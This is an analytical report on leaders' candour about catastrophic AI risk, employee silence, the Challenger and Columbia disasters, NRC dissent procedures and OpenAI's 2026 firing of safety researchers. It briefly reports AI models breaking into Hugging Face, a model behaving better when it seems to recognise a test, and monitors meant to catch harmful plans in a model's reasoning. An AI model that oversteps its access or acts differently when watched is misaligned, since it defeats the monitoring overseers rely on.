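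In the first study, board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive shared or sought more feedback. The second study, a field experiment, randomly assigned leaders to share feedback or to seek it. A year later, sharing had improved psychological safety in their teams, but seeking had made no lasting difference.

Two years later, Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. Leaders who had asked for criticism sometimes became defensive or did nothing about it, and employees noticed. Leaders who had shared criticism they had received felt bound to keep the public commitment they had made. Their employees responded with franker and more specific feedback, which the leaders could act on. The leaders' reputations for competence did not suffer.

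A frontier developer could easily copy this. At a company meeting, an Anthropic executive could read out the harshest internal comment on a draft Risk Report and explain what the company was doing about it. Staff would learn that somebody had attacked the official judgment without being punished.

But the leaders in the experiment were sharing criticism of their own performance, much as an AI company leader would by saying, "Several of you think I'm underestimating this risk." The experiment provides little evidence about how a team would react to a different kind of disclosure, such as "I think there's a one-in-four chance that this ends in catastrophe."

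### "It is uncertain" and "I am uncertain"

Experiments on advice suggest that listeners distinguish between leaders saying that the facts are uncertain and leaders sounding unsure of themselves. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after hearing from an advisor. Participants rated confident advisors above those who said they were "not sure", but they did not mark advisors down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice included the uncertainty.

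The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when an advisor who seemed confident added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later measured whether people replaced their own forecast with the advisor's. In all but one of the studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to do so when the advisor gave a confidence interval around the estimate, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

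Research on public trust gives similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read short news texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave only a figure, some added a numerical range, and some said only in words that the figure was uncertain. Mentioning uncertainty lowered trust slightly, mostly when it was expressed in words. A 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that vague wording damaged trust in the information more than a range did. It advises communicators who have a range not to replace it with a general remark that there is some uncertainty.

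These studies mostly concern official statistics, which are measured quantities. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* points out that van der Bles and colleagues did not test probabilities that express beliefs. A 25% chance of catastrophe is that kind of probability. The advice studies are closer to this case because their advisors gave odds on future events, but participants soon learned who was right or could easily imagine learning it.

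Pooling more studies doesn't reveal a large penalty either. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source, with 23 of the 28 showing no clear effect. But an average of zero can hide differences between kinds of uncertainty, and a frank account of AI risk has to include both gaps in knowledge and disagreement among experts. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, a very small amount, while reporting disagreement among experts had a negative effect, at −0.12.

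The listener's existing opinion may also matter. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that people would trust hedged evidence less when it agreed with what they already thought. If this applies to AI companies, a worried safety researcher could hear the chief executive's caveats as backsliding, while a sceptical colleague could find them reassuringly honest.

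The strongest evidence against candour comes from five experiments specifically on leaders, which Alzahawi and Flynn report in *Does Expressing Uncertainty Help or Harm Leaders*. Leaders who expressed uncertainty seemed less effective, less competent and less warm. People followed their advice less, chose them less often as leaders and gave them smaller rewards. The researchers looked for a moderate level of uncertainty that might help leaders, and for followers who might not mind it, but found neither.

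This result is hard to reconcile with the advice studies unless the kind of uncertainty matters. In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) asked 259 people to read about leaders choosing between two options, such as innovation projects. Readers preferred leaders who said "It is uncertain" to leaders who said "I am uncertain" by about one standard deviation, a large effect. In later experiments, the average gap in perceived competence was roughly half that. When asked directly, participants in those experiments said leaders should be open about uncertainty, even though they had rated leaders lower for expressing it in the first person. Asking employees what they want may therefore not predict how they will judge a leader.

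In September 2026, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote on X about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, adding "I'm honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). On the evidence above, a leader who writes something like that could lose some authority. An executive with the same doubts could instead tell staff that no existing test shows whether current safety methods will work on the next model, that there is perhaps a one-in-four chance they won't, and that the company will hold the training run until it has specified results. Staff would learn more from this version, and the executive would probably sound more competent.

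Saying "It is uncertain" instead of "I am uncertain" would also sometimes be false. If the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage had said "It is uncertain what these agents are doing", they would have presented a gap in their own knowledge as a fact about the world. Løhre and Teigen found that people accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. A leader who doesn't understand what a model is doing can say so with fairly little harm to morale or trust, as long as they announce a pause immediately afterward.

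### From a merger to a catastrophe

A merger threatens some employees' jobs, and they find out within a year or two whether they still have them. Employees at an AI company are helping to build a technology they fear could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including their children, and their leaders may never be able to announce that the danger has passed.

Frank communication during a merger works partly because a plant manager can answer employees' questions, such as which departments will close. No executive can tell an engineer whether AI will kill everyone, so a meeting about that is unlikely to bring the relief that came with the merger preview. Executives can answer smaller questions, such as whether the next model has passed its monitoring tests, who can stop a training run, and what happens to people who object. Answering these might help because, as a review by Alquist in *Dealing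 with Uncertain Situations* proposes, uncertainty is probably most unpleasant when the facts exist and you are the one who doesn't know them. Employees are in that position when they suspect that leaders have seen a bad test result, and leaders can end that uncertainty by telling them what the tests showed.

The slow resolution also makes it hard for leaders to earn trust by being right. Factory workers learn within months whether their manager told them the truth about the closures. But suppose one AI executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97% if the first is right and 73% if the second is. An employee who initially found them equally believable should, after three such years, put only a 57% chance on the first being right.

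So leaders have to show, on other questions, the honesty that seems to make job previews work. They could publish forecasts that staff can check soon, such as a 70% chance that the next model passes a particular test, and report how often these came true. A good record would show that a leader gives real estimates and admits mistakes, though it would not prove that the leader was right about extinction.

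The hardest difference to study is that AI company employees may be complicit in the danger they are warned about. A factory worker has no reason to feel guilty about a merger. More than half of the 80 people in the survey reported guilt, and most of them were presumably trying to reduce harm. A frank warning might make someone who trains frontier models feel guilty as well as afraid, or it might prompt them to move to safety work, which would relieve both feelings. None of the merger or job preview studies measured anything like this.

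| Finding from other settings | Does it apply to catastrophic AI risk? |
|---|---|
| Fuller information softens the blow of a merger | In part. Leaders can explain plans and test results but cannot settle the outcome |
| A frank preview makes an employer seem honest | Probably, if staff can check some of what leaders tell them |
| A frank preview slightly improves retention | Unknown. Somebody who believes the warning may decide that staying is wrong |
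| Leaders who share criticism of themselves make teams safer to speak in | Probably, since it depends little on the subject of the criticism |
| Ranges and probabilities cost little trust | Probably for test results, less clearly for guesses about extinction |
| Morale can return to its earlier level | Doubtful while the danger keeps growing |

Low morale is also a less reliable sign of failure here than in a merger. The safety staff who warned Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet were presumably worried when they wrote, and the company was better off because they spoke up. If companies counted such anxiety as damage in staff surveys, leaders would have an incentive to withhold information about risks. Companies should want to know whether staff are sleeping, whether they believe what leaders tell them, and whether they would report a bad result, since one of these could improve while another gets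 worse.

A large developer could test this better than the merger researchers did. It might choose 20 of 40 teams at random to receive a full briefing on its leaders' risk judgment, survey all 40 anonymously, and brief the other 20 a month after the first. Randomizing many teams would solve the merger study's problem of having only two plants. However, someone in the first 20 teams would probably share the briefing with the others before the survey.

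## Why do employees keep quiet about risks they see?

Leaders depend on staff to report signs of danger, but staff in many organisations hold back. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) drew on interviews with 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

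All 40 participants were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of when people speak up at work, so they may have had more experiences to report than most employees. Many of their concerns were about pay or a colleague's competence, but 35% had kept quiet about problems in how their organisation worked or performed, and 22.5% about disagreements with company policies or decisions. A researcher who privately thinks the chief executive is too optimistic about AI risk would belong in the last group.

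### From noticing a danger to speaking

Before speaking up, an employee has to notice a danger, judge whether it is real, guess how a manager will react, and decide whether the chance of changing anything is worth the personal risk. Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer sees that a model behaves better whenever it seems to recognise a test. The researcher might respond very differently depending on who leads the company.

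| Step | Leader has said "Our safety methods work" | Leader has said "They may fail on the next model, and odd test results would be the first sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Takes the result for a glitch | Recognises the sign the leader described |
| Judge whether it is real | Wants strong evidence before contradicting the leader | Thinks even weak evidence is worth mentioning |
| Guess the reaction | Expects to look like a critic | Expects to look helpful |
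| Weigh futility against cost | Assumes leaders have already decided | Thinks the result could still change the decision |
| Speak or stay silent | Says nothing, or puts it so mildly that nobody acts | Reports the result and how unsure it is |

Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence at an AI company, but research elsewhere supports parts of it. A leader who voices doubt could also discourage employees from speaking up. If the chief executive already talks about a 25% chance of catastrophe, an employee who sees another worrying result may assume that leaders know about it.

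### Rules nobody wrote down

Many people stay silent without feeling especially afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, on the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a plan or process personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
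- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up hurts your career.

In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson explain that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place." Employees can bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, so a new manager may face silence without having done anything to cause it.

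The rule about solid data is a particular problem for catastrophic risk. Early warnings rarely come with solid data, and nobody has a complete solution for aligning superintelligence, so an employee who followed the rule would wait to speak up until the danger was obvious.

Fear also matters more when people are unsure. *The Influence of Psychological Safety and Confidence in Knowledge on Employee Knowledge Sharing* (Siemsen et al., 2009) found that the less confident manufacturing and service workers were in what they knew, the more their willingness to share it depended on psychological safety. A team that readily reports a definite bug may therefore keep quiet about a vague suspicion.

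### How will the boss react?

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson called learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors.

Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behavior when members rated themselves, but only 35% when managers outside the team rated them. People who feel good about their team probably rate it highly on everything, which inflates the 63% figure. The 35% figure is still substantial, but it is a correlation, and teams may also come to feel safe because they have discussed errors without anything bad happening.

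Teams within this company differed a lot. In Edmondson's earlier research at a hospital, a nurse on one team said people were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse on another said, "You get put on trial!" An AI company's chief executive could likewise hear frank objections from the alignment team every week and wrongly assume that the people building the training software would speak just as freely.

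The furniture teams felt safer when they had enough resources and information, and probably also when their leaders were supportive and coached them. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied leaders in a restaurant chain, first surveying 3,149 crew members and then following 223 shift managers. A manager's openness to input was the behavior most consistently related to how much employees spoke up. Having an inspiring leader was related to speaking up in the first study but not in the second, which accounted for how much people had spoken up before.

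The effects were modest. Leaders' behavior explained an extra 6% of the variation in how much employees spoke up in the first study and 2% in the second, according to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*. Detert and Burris suspected that openness might matter more where employees can't easily move to another firm. Cooks can usually find work at another restaurant. Many AI researchers can move easily too, but leaving may mean giving up shares or access to the best models.

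In the second restaurant study, a boss's openness was more strongly related to how much shift managers spoke up when the boss rated them as better performers. A leader who welcomes criticism may therefore draw more of it mainly from the better performers.

Senior leaders also affect what people tell their immediate managers. In interviews for Detert and Treviño's *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010), when employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as they cited their direct bosses. An engineer with a sympathetic manager may still keep quiet after watching an executive dismiss a question at a company meeting.

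Better evidence of cause and effect comes from a trial at a global healthcare company. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, encouraged managers of over 1,000 teams to hold regular one-to-one meetings and randomly varied their focus. Meetings that focused on employees' psychological needs increased psychological safety. An AI company could adopt these meetings cheaply, but a team that feels safer will not necessarily report more risks. Coutifaris and Grant's experiment, in which leaders shared criticism of themselves, also does not settle whether it would.

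### Futility, labels and retaliation

When Milliken and colleagues asked their interviewees why they had kept quiet, 30% said they feared being seen as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer. The next most common reasons were damage to relationships (27.5%), futility (25%), retaliation (22.5%) and harm to somebody else (20%). Many gave several reasons.

A ban on retaliation can reassure people who fear losing their job or a promotion, but it can't stop colleagues from thinking that someone is difficult. Interviewees expected that if they were seen as difficult, they would lose their colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do their work. At an AI company, a researcher with that reputation might no longer hear about unreleased models or get computing power for experiments, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had retaliated.

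Employees also learn from one another to keep quiet. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) proposed that people swap stories and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The interviews three years later gave this some support, as 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet said colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. An *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, found that only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

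Employees at a company may speak up often and still withhold a lot. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between speaking up and withholding, so how much people speak up explains about 2% of the variation in how much they withhold. For example, an engineer might post ten suggestions a week but never mention the one result that seems frightening.

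Speaking up was more strongly related to whether people thought they could have an impact, and staying silent to whether they felt safe. If a leader announces that a release date is final, even employees who aren't afraid may stop making suggestions. Employees who worry about their reputation may still keep quiet after a leader promises to consider every objection.

In a review of 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021, Elizabeth Morrison treats this result as a challenge to much of the field, according to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*. The review also found that supervisors gave high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status colleagues did it more often. People with better access to formal channels such as suggestion boxes used them for helpful ideas but still withheld some things that might upset the group.

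Most of this research is correlational, and much of it relies on people's reports of their own behavior. The standard questionnaires also cover speaking up to improve the organisation rather than to expose misconduct or fraud, and Morrison considers this the field's biggest blind spot. Research on physical safety is closer to the subject of this report. In *See something, say something*, Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues combined 49 studies with 50,856 participants and found that people spoke up about hazards significantly more where leaders and co-workers supported safety. But an AI researcher often has no evidence as definite as the broken guardrail a warehouse worker can point to.

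### Challenger: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

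Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* traces how people had reached these figures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out early failures of new designs gave about 1 in 50, and special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Ullian's method did not support a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also used two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the chance of a rocket failure on any flight.

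Feynman reasoned similarly about the shuttle's main engines. They had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of the failures he dated came in the second half of that time. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, that is a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission. NASA's engineers estimated 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to claimed 1 in 100,000.

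NASA's managers had not counted failures this way. They argued that data from unmanned rockets didn't apply, because when people are on board the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The managers also said they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities, so he wondered why the engineers' judgment was so different from theirs.

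A run of successful flights may have helped the managers stay confident. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99^24 ≈ 79%

At 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 successful flights was almost 100%. So someone who initially found the two estimates equally believable should have been only about 56% confident in management's after those flights.

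The O-rings were better evidence, because they kept coming back damaged. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Engineers had found that a ring failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, that doesn't show the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

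### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected launch morning to be far colder than any previous launch. In a conference call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. More hot gas had leaked past the O-rings on that flight than on any other. But gas had also leaked on a warm day, so the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause.

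Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed things going in the wrong direction. NASA did not accept Thiokol's recommendation and asked the company to reassess.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Roger Boisjoly and another engineer argued again for a delay. An executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

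According to Boisjoly's account, which the Online Ethics Center published with teaching notes, NASA accepted the new recommendation promptly and "without any probing discussion". When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, none of the engineers answered. The reversal had upset Boisjoly so much that he later had no memory of the question. The teaching notes point out that NASA had put the burden of proof on those who thought the launch was risky, when engineers normally had to show that it was safe.

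Boisjoly objected more than once and fell silent only after managers had overruled him. The commission concluded in its chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts.

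In *An Accident Rooted in History*, the commission found that NASA had for years minimized the joint problems in management briefings and reports, even as they became more serious, and had finally treated them as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that managers and engineers had together come to accept the damage over successive flights, without breaking NASA's rules. If she is right, even a perfect system for reporting violations might not have saved the crew.

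### What Columbia showed had not changed

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Foam had come off on most earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers treated it mainly as a maintenance problem. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, and all seven crew members died.

While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers tried to get military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Managers wanted to know whether there was a mandatory requirement for the pictures. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but they had to show that it might be dangerous before they could get them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch.

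Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal to ask for pictures wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and he told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Not jumping the chain of command was one of the rules Detert and Edmondson later identified, and Rocha followed it even though he thought lives might be at stake.

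The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. The agency still relied on past success as evidence of safety, and its managers still didn't hear the strongest version of their engineers' concerns. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, about one in every 68 flights, which is fairly close to the engineers' old estimate.

### When an objector has only a different estimate

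An employee who thinks a risk is 10% when the manager thinks it is 1% can't point to a broken rule. Both may have read the same test results, and the manager's estimate usually prevails because the manager makes the decision.

The objector will also usually look wrong. If ten engineers each correctly warn of a 10% chance of failure on separate projects, and managers ignore them all, about nine of the projects will probably be fine. If managers listen and delay, people will notice the delay but won't see the accident it prevented. If NASA had postponed Challenger's launch until a warm day, Boisjoly's colleagues might have remembered him as the engineer who held up a launch over inconclusive data.

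Leaders can reduce this problem by defining failure in advance and keeping to that definition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA eventually counted only a completely broken one, and Feynman noted that by this definition no engine had yet failed. An engineer only had to find a crack to show a failure under the FAA's rule, but had to argue about how fast cracks grow under NASA's.

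An AI company's equivalent might be a rule that a model can't run with internet access if its monitor misses more than a set share of hidden attacks. A researcher could then report a number instead of contradicting an executive. But no list of thresholds will cover every danger, so employees also need a way to object when all they have is a judgment.

### A formal right to disagree about nuclear safety

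The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has had a process for employee dissent for over 40 years. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion, a written explanation of the disagreement and of what might happen if the agency does nothing. The employee does not have to accuse anyone of misconduct.

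If the opinion meets the filing requirements, the NRC appoints a panel, usually of three people, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel writes a report, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. A separate procedure lets staff record an objection to a document before the agency issues it, so the person signing it has to see and answer the objection.

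In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, began arguing that the agency was too relaxed about cracks in steam generator tubes, which keep radioactive water inside a reactor's cooling system. The agency's process eventually gave this disputed estimate of risk a serious hearing, but it took about a decade. In 2001 an expert advisory committee found that several of the concerns had merit and needed more research, although it did not recommend abandoning the rules Hopenfeld had criticised.

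Other cases show why staff might doubt that speaking up is worth the effort. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should not operate until its owner showed that the equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected his opinion and then his appeal. The rejections don't prove that the process failed, since Peck may have been wrong about the faults, but the agency was judging a complaint about its own position. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical weakness in nearly all American reactors petitioned the agency as private citizens, even though they could have filed internally.

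The process also doesn't remove the fear of reprisal. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some employees who had formally disagreed said they had suffered for it, for instance in their performance ratings. Even if some were mistaken about the cause, colleagues who heard their stories could reasonably have become more cautious. When people speak up less because they fear the consequences, this is known as a chilling effect. OpenAI's three dismissed safety researchers described something similar among their former colleagues.

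A frontier developer that copied the NRC's panels would need them to work much faster, because a four-month review could end after the company had released the model and begun training its successor. The company might give the panel a week, let it delay the release while it worked, and include at least one member who does not report to the executive in charge. It could also tell all staff how many objections it had received and what it had changed in response, since a quarter of Milliken's interviewees had kept quiet partly because they thought nothing would happen if they spoke up.

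## What happened to AI company employees who raised concerns?

Most employees who raise a concern at a frontier developer probably keep their jobs but don't win the argument. For example, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats repeated this account, which they took from the New York Times, in a letter to Sam Altman on October 29, 2026. The two employees had a point, because OpenAI's new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when the company later replayed the incident through them.

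The lawmakers were writing mainly about three other OpenAI employees, whom the company had fired a month earlier.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In the week of September 28, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it planning something harmful. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

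The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. Forlini reported that OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and each of them also posted an account of events on X.

| Employee | Reason the employee says OpenAI gave | The employee's reply |
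|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

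In the letter, the three also deny rumours that they were the source for a September article in The Information about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They say they had no motive to leak it, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard allegations about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised these with them.

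OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It did not say which of them had done what.

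OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on October 7, the day before the letter appeared. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. The leader also "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to embed outside safety auditors in the company, keep frontier models monitorable, and support open discussion between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety groups.

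Later in October, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had disappearing messages turned on. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. OpenAI had another reason to worry about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

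### Were the dismissals retaliation?

Whether OpenAI retaliated depends on its motive, because retaliation means punishing someone for raising or reporting a concern. The public evidence on motive is limited, and nearly all of it comes from the two sides in the dispute.

Some of the evidence supports the researchers. Two of the three had helped investigate an incident that badly embarrassed the company, and both say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety groups. Balesni was also seeking commitments that could have stopped OpenAI from using some model designs. He called the firings a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. If OpenAI had a strong case, it could have replied, at least privately, with a date, a document and the rule that was broken.

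All three employees worked on safety, but this is weaker evidence of unfair enforcement than it seems. Safety researchers deal with outside evaluators far more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break a rule about sharing information. A company that enforced the rule fairly could still fire mostly safety staff.

OpenAI's best evidence that it did not punish people for worrying about AI is that it kept hundreds of employees who had voiced concerns. According to the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. But the letter expressed a general opinion that OpenAI endorsed, whereas Korbak and Balesni were giving outsiders the means to check OpenAI's work.

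The disappearing messages are also inconclusive. A company investigating a leak will see them as a way of hiding evidence, but many people who work on security use them by habit. Once the messages are gone, neither side can easily prove what they contained. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, so OpenAI would have had a security reason to care about them, whoever received them.

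The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more harshly because of their work. Outsiders could test this by comparing the dismissals with how the company handles similar breaches. Suppose OpenAI had caught 20 other employees sending comparable information outside without approval, perhaps to a supplier or an investor. Its account would be fairly convincing if it had fired 18 of them, but the researchers' account would be much more credible if it had fired two and warned the rest. The lawmakers asked OpenAI a similar question. They wanted to know by November 13 whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

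### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. The best-known earlier case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 for alleged leaking. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to two or so board members. Leaders were unhappy about this, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He said the human resources official told him it was racist to worry about spying by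 the Chinese Communist Party.

The alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this timeline was already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year timetable for the Superalignment project.

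OpenAI said that the security concerns he raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed many of his other claims. Nobody has published the memo, the warning or a record of the final meeting.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. If that is accurate, sharing the document with outsiders would have led only to another warning had he not also raised a concern with the board. The board supervises the executives, so penalising an employee for writing to it would be retaliation on almost any definition. If OpenAI's version is accurate, he was fired for sharing a document that he had misjudged.

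Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's in 2026. Both say they removed sensitive details from what they shared with outsiders, and both believed this kind of sharing was normal. OpenAI could have learned from Aschenbrenner's case that its researchers and managers disagreed about what counted as confidential.

### Could staff tell where the line was?

OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the company was writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, because it had never done anything similar, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. They also say that board members and senior executives knew about Balesni's work with other companies, and that he believed they supported it.

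Both sides could be right. The general rule against sending model designs to outsiders may have been clear, while how it applied to the investigation was not. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records for six days. An employee who had seen evaluators read a document under those terms might not have known whether they could discuss it with the evaluators on Signal a week later. If Wang's account is right, the outcome in her case is even harder to predict from a written rule, because she reported the mistake herself and had already asked the company to remove the access that caused it.

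The October memo did not help much with this problem. The three had asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The memo assured staff that they could raise concerns, but it did not make clear whether they could talk to an organisation such as METR.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on November 16, when it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The letter had warned that the company might use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test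 OpenAI's monitoring again.

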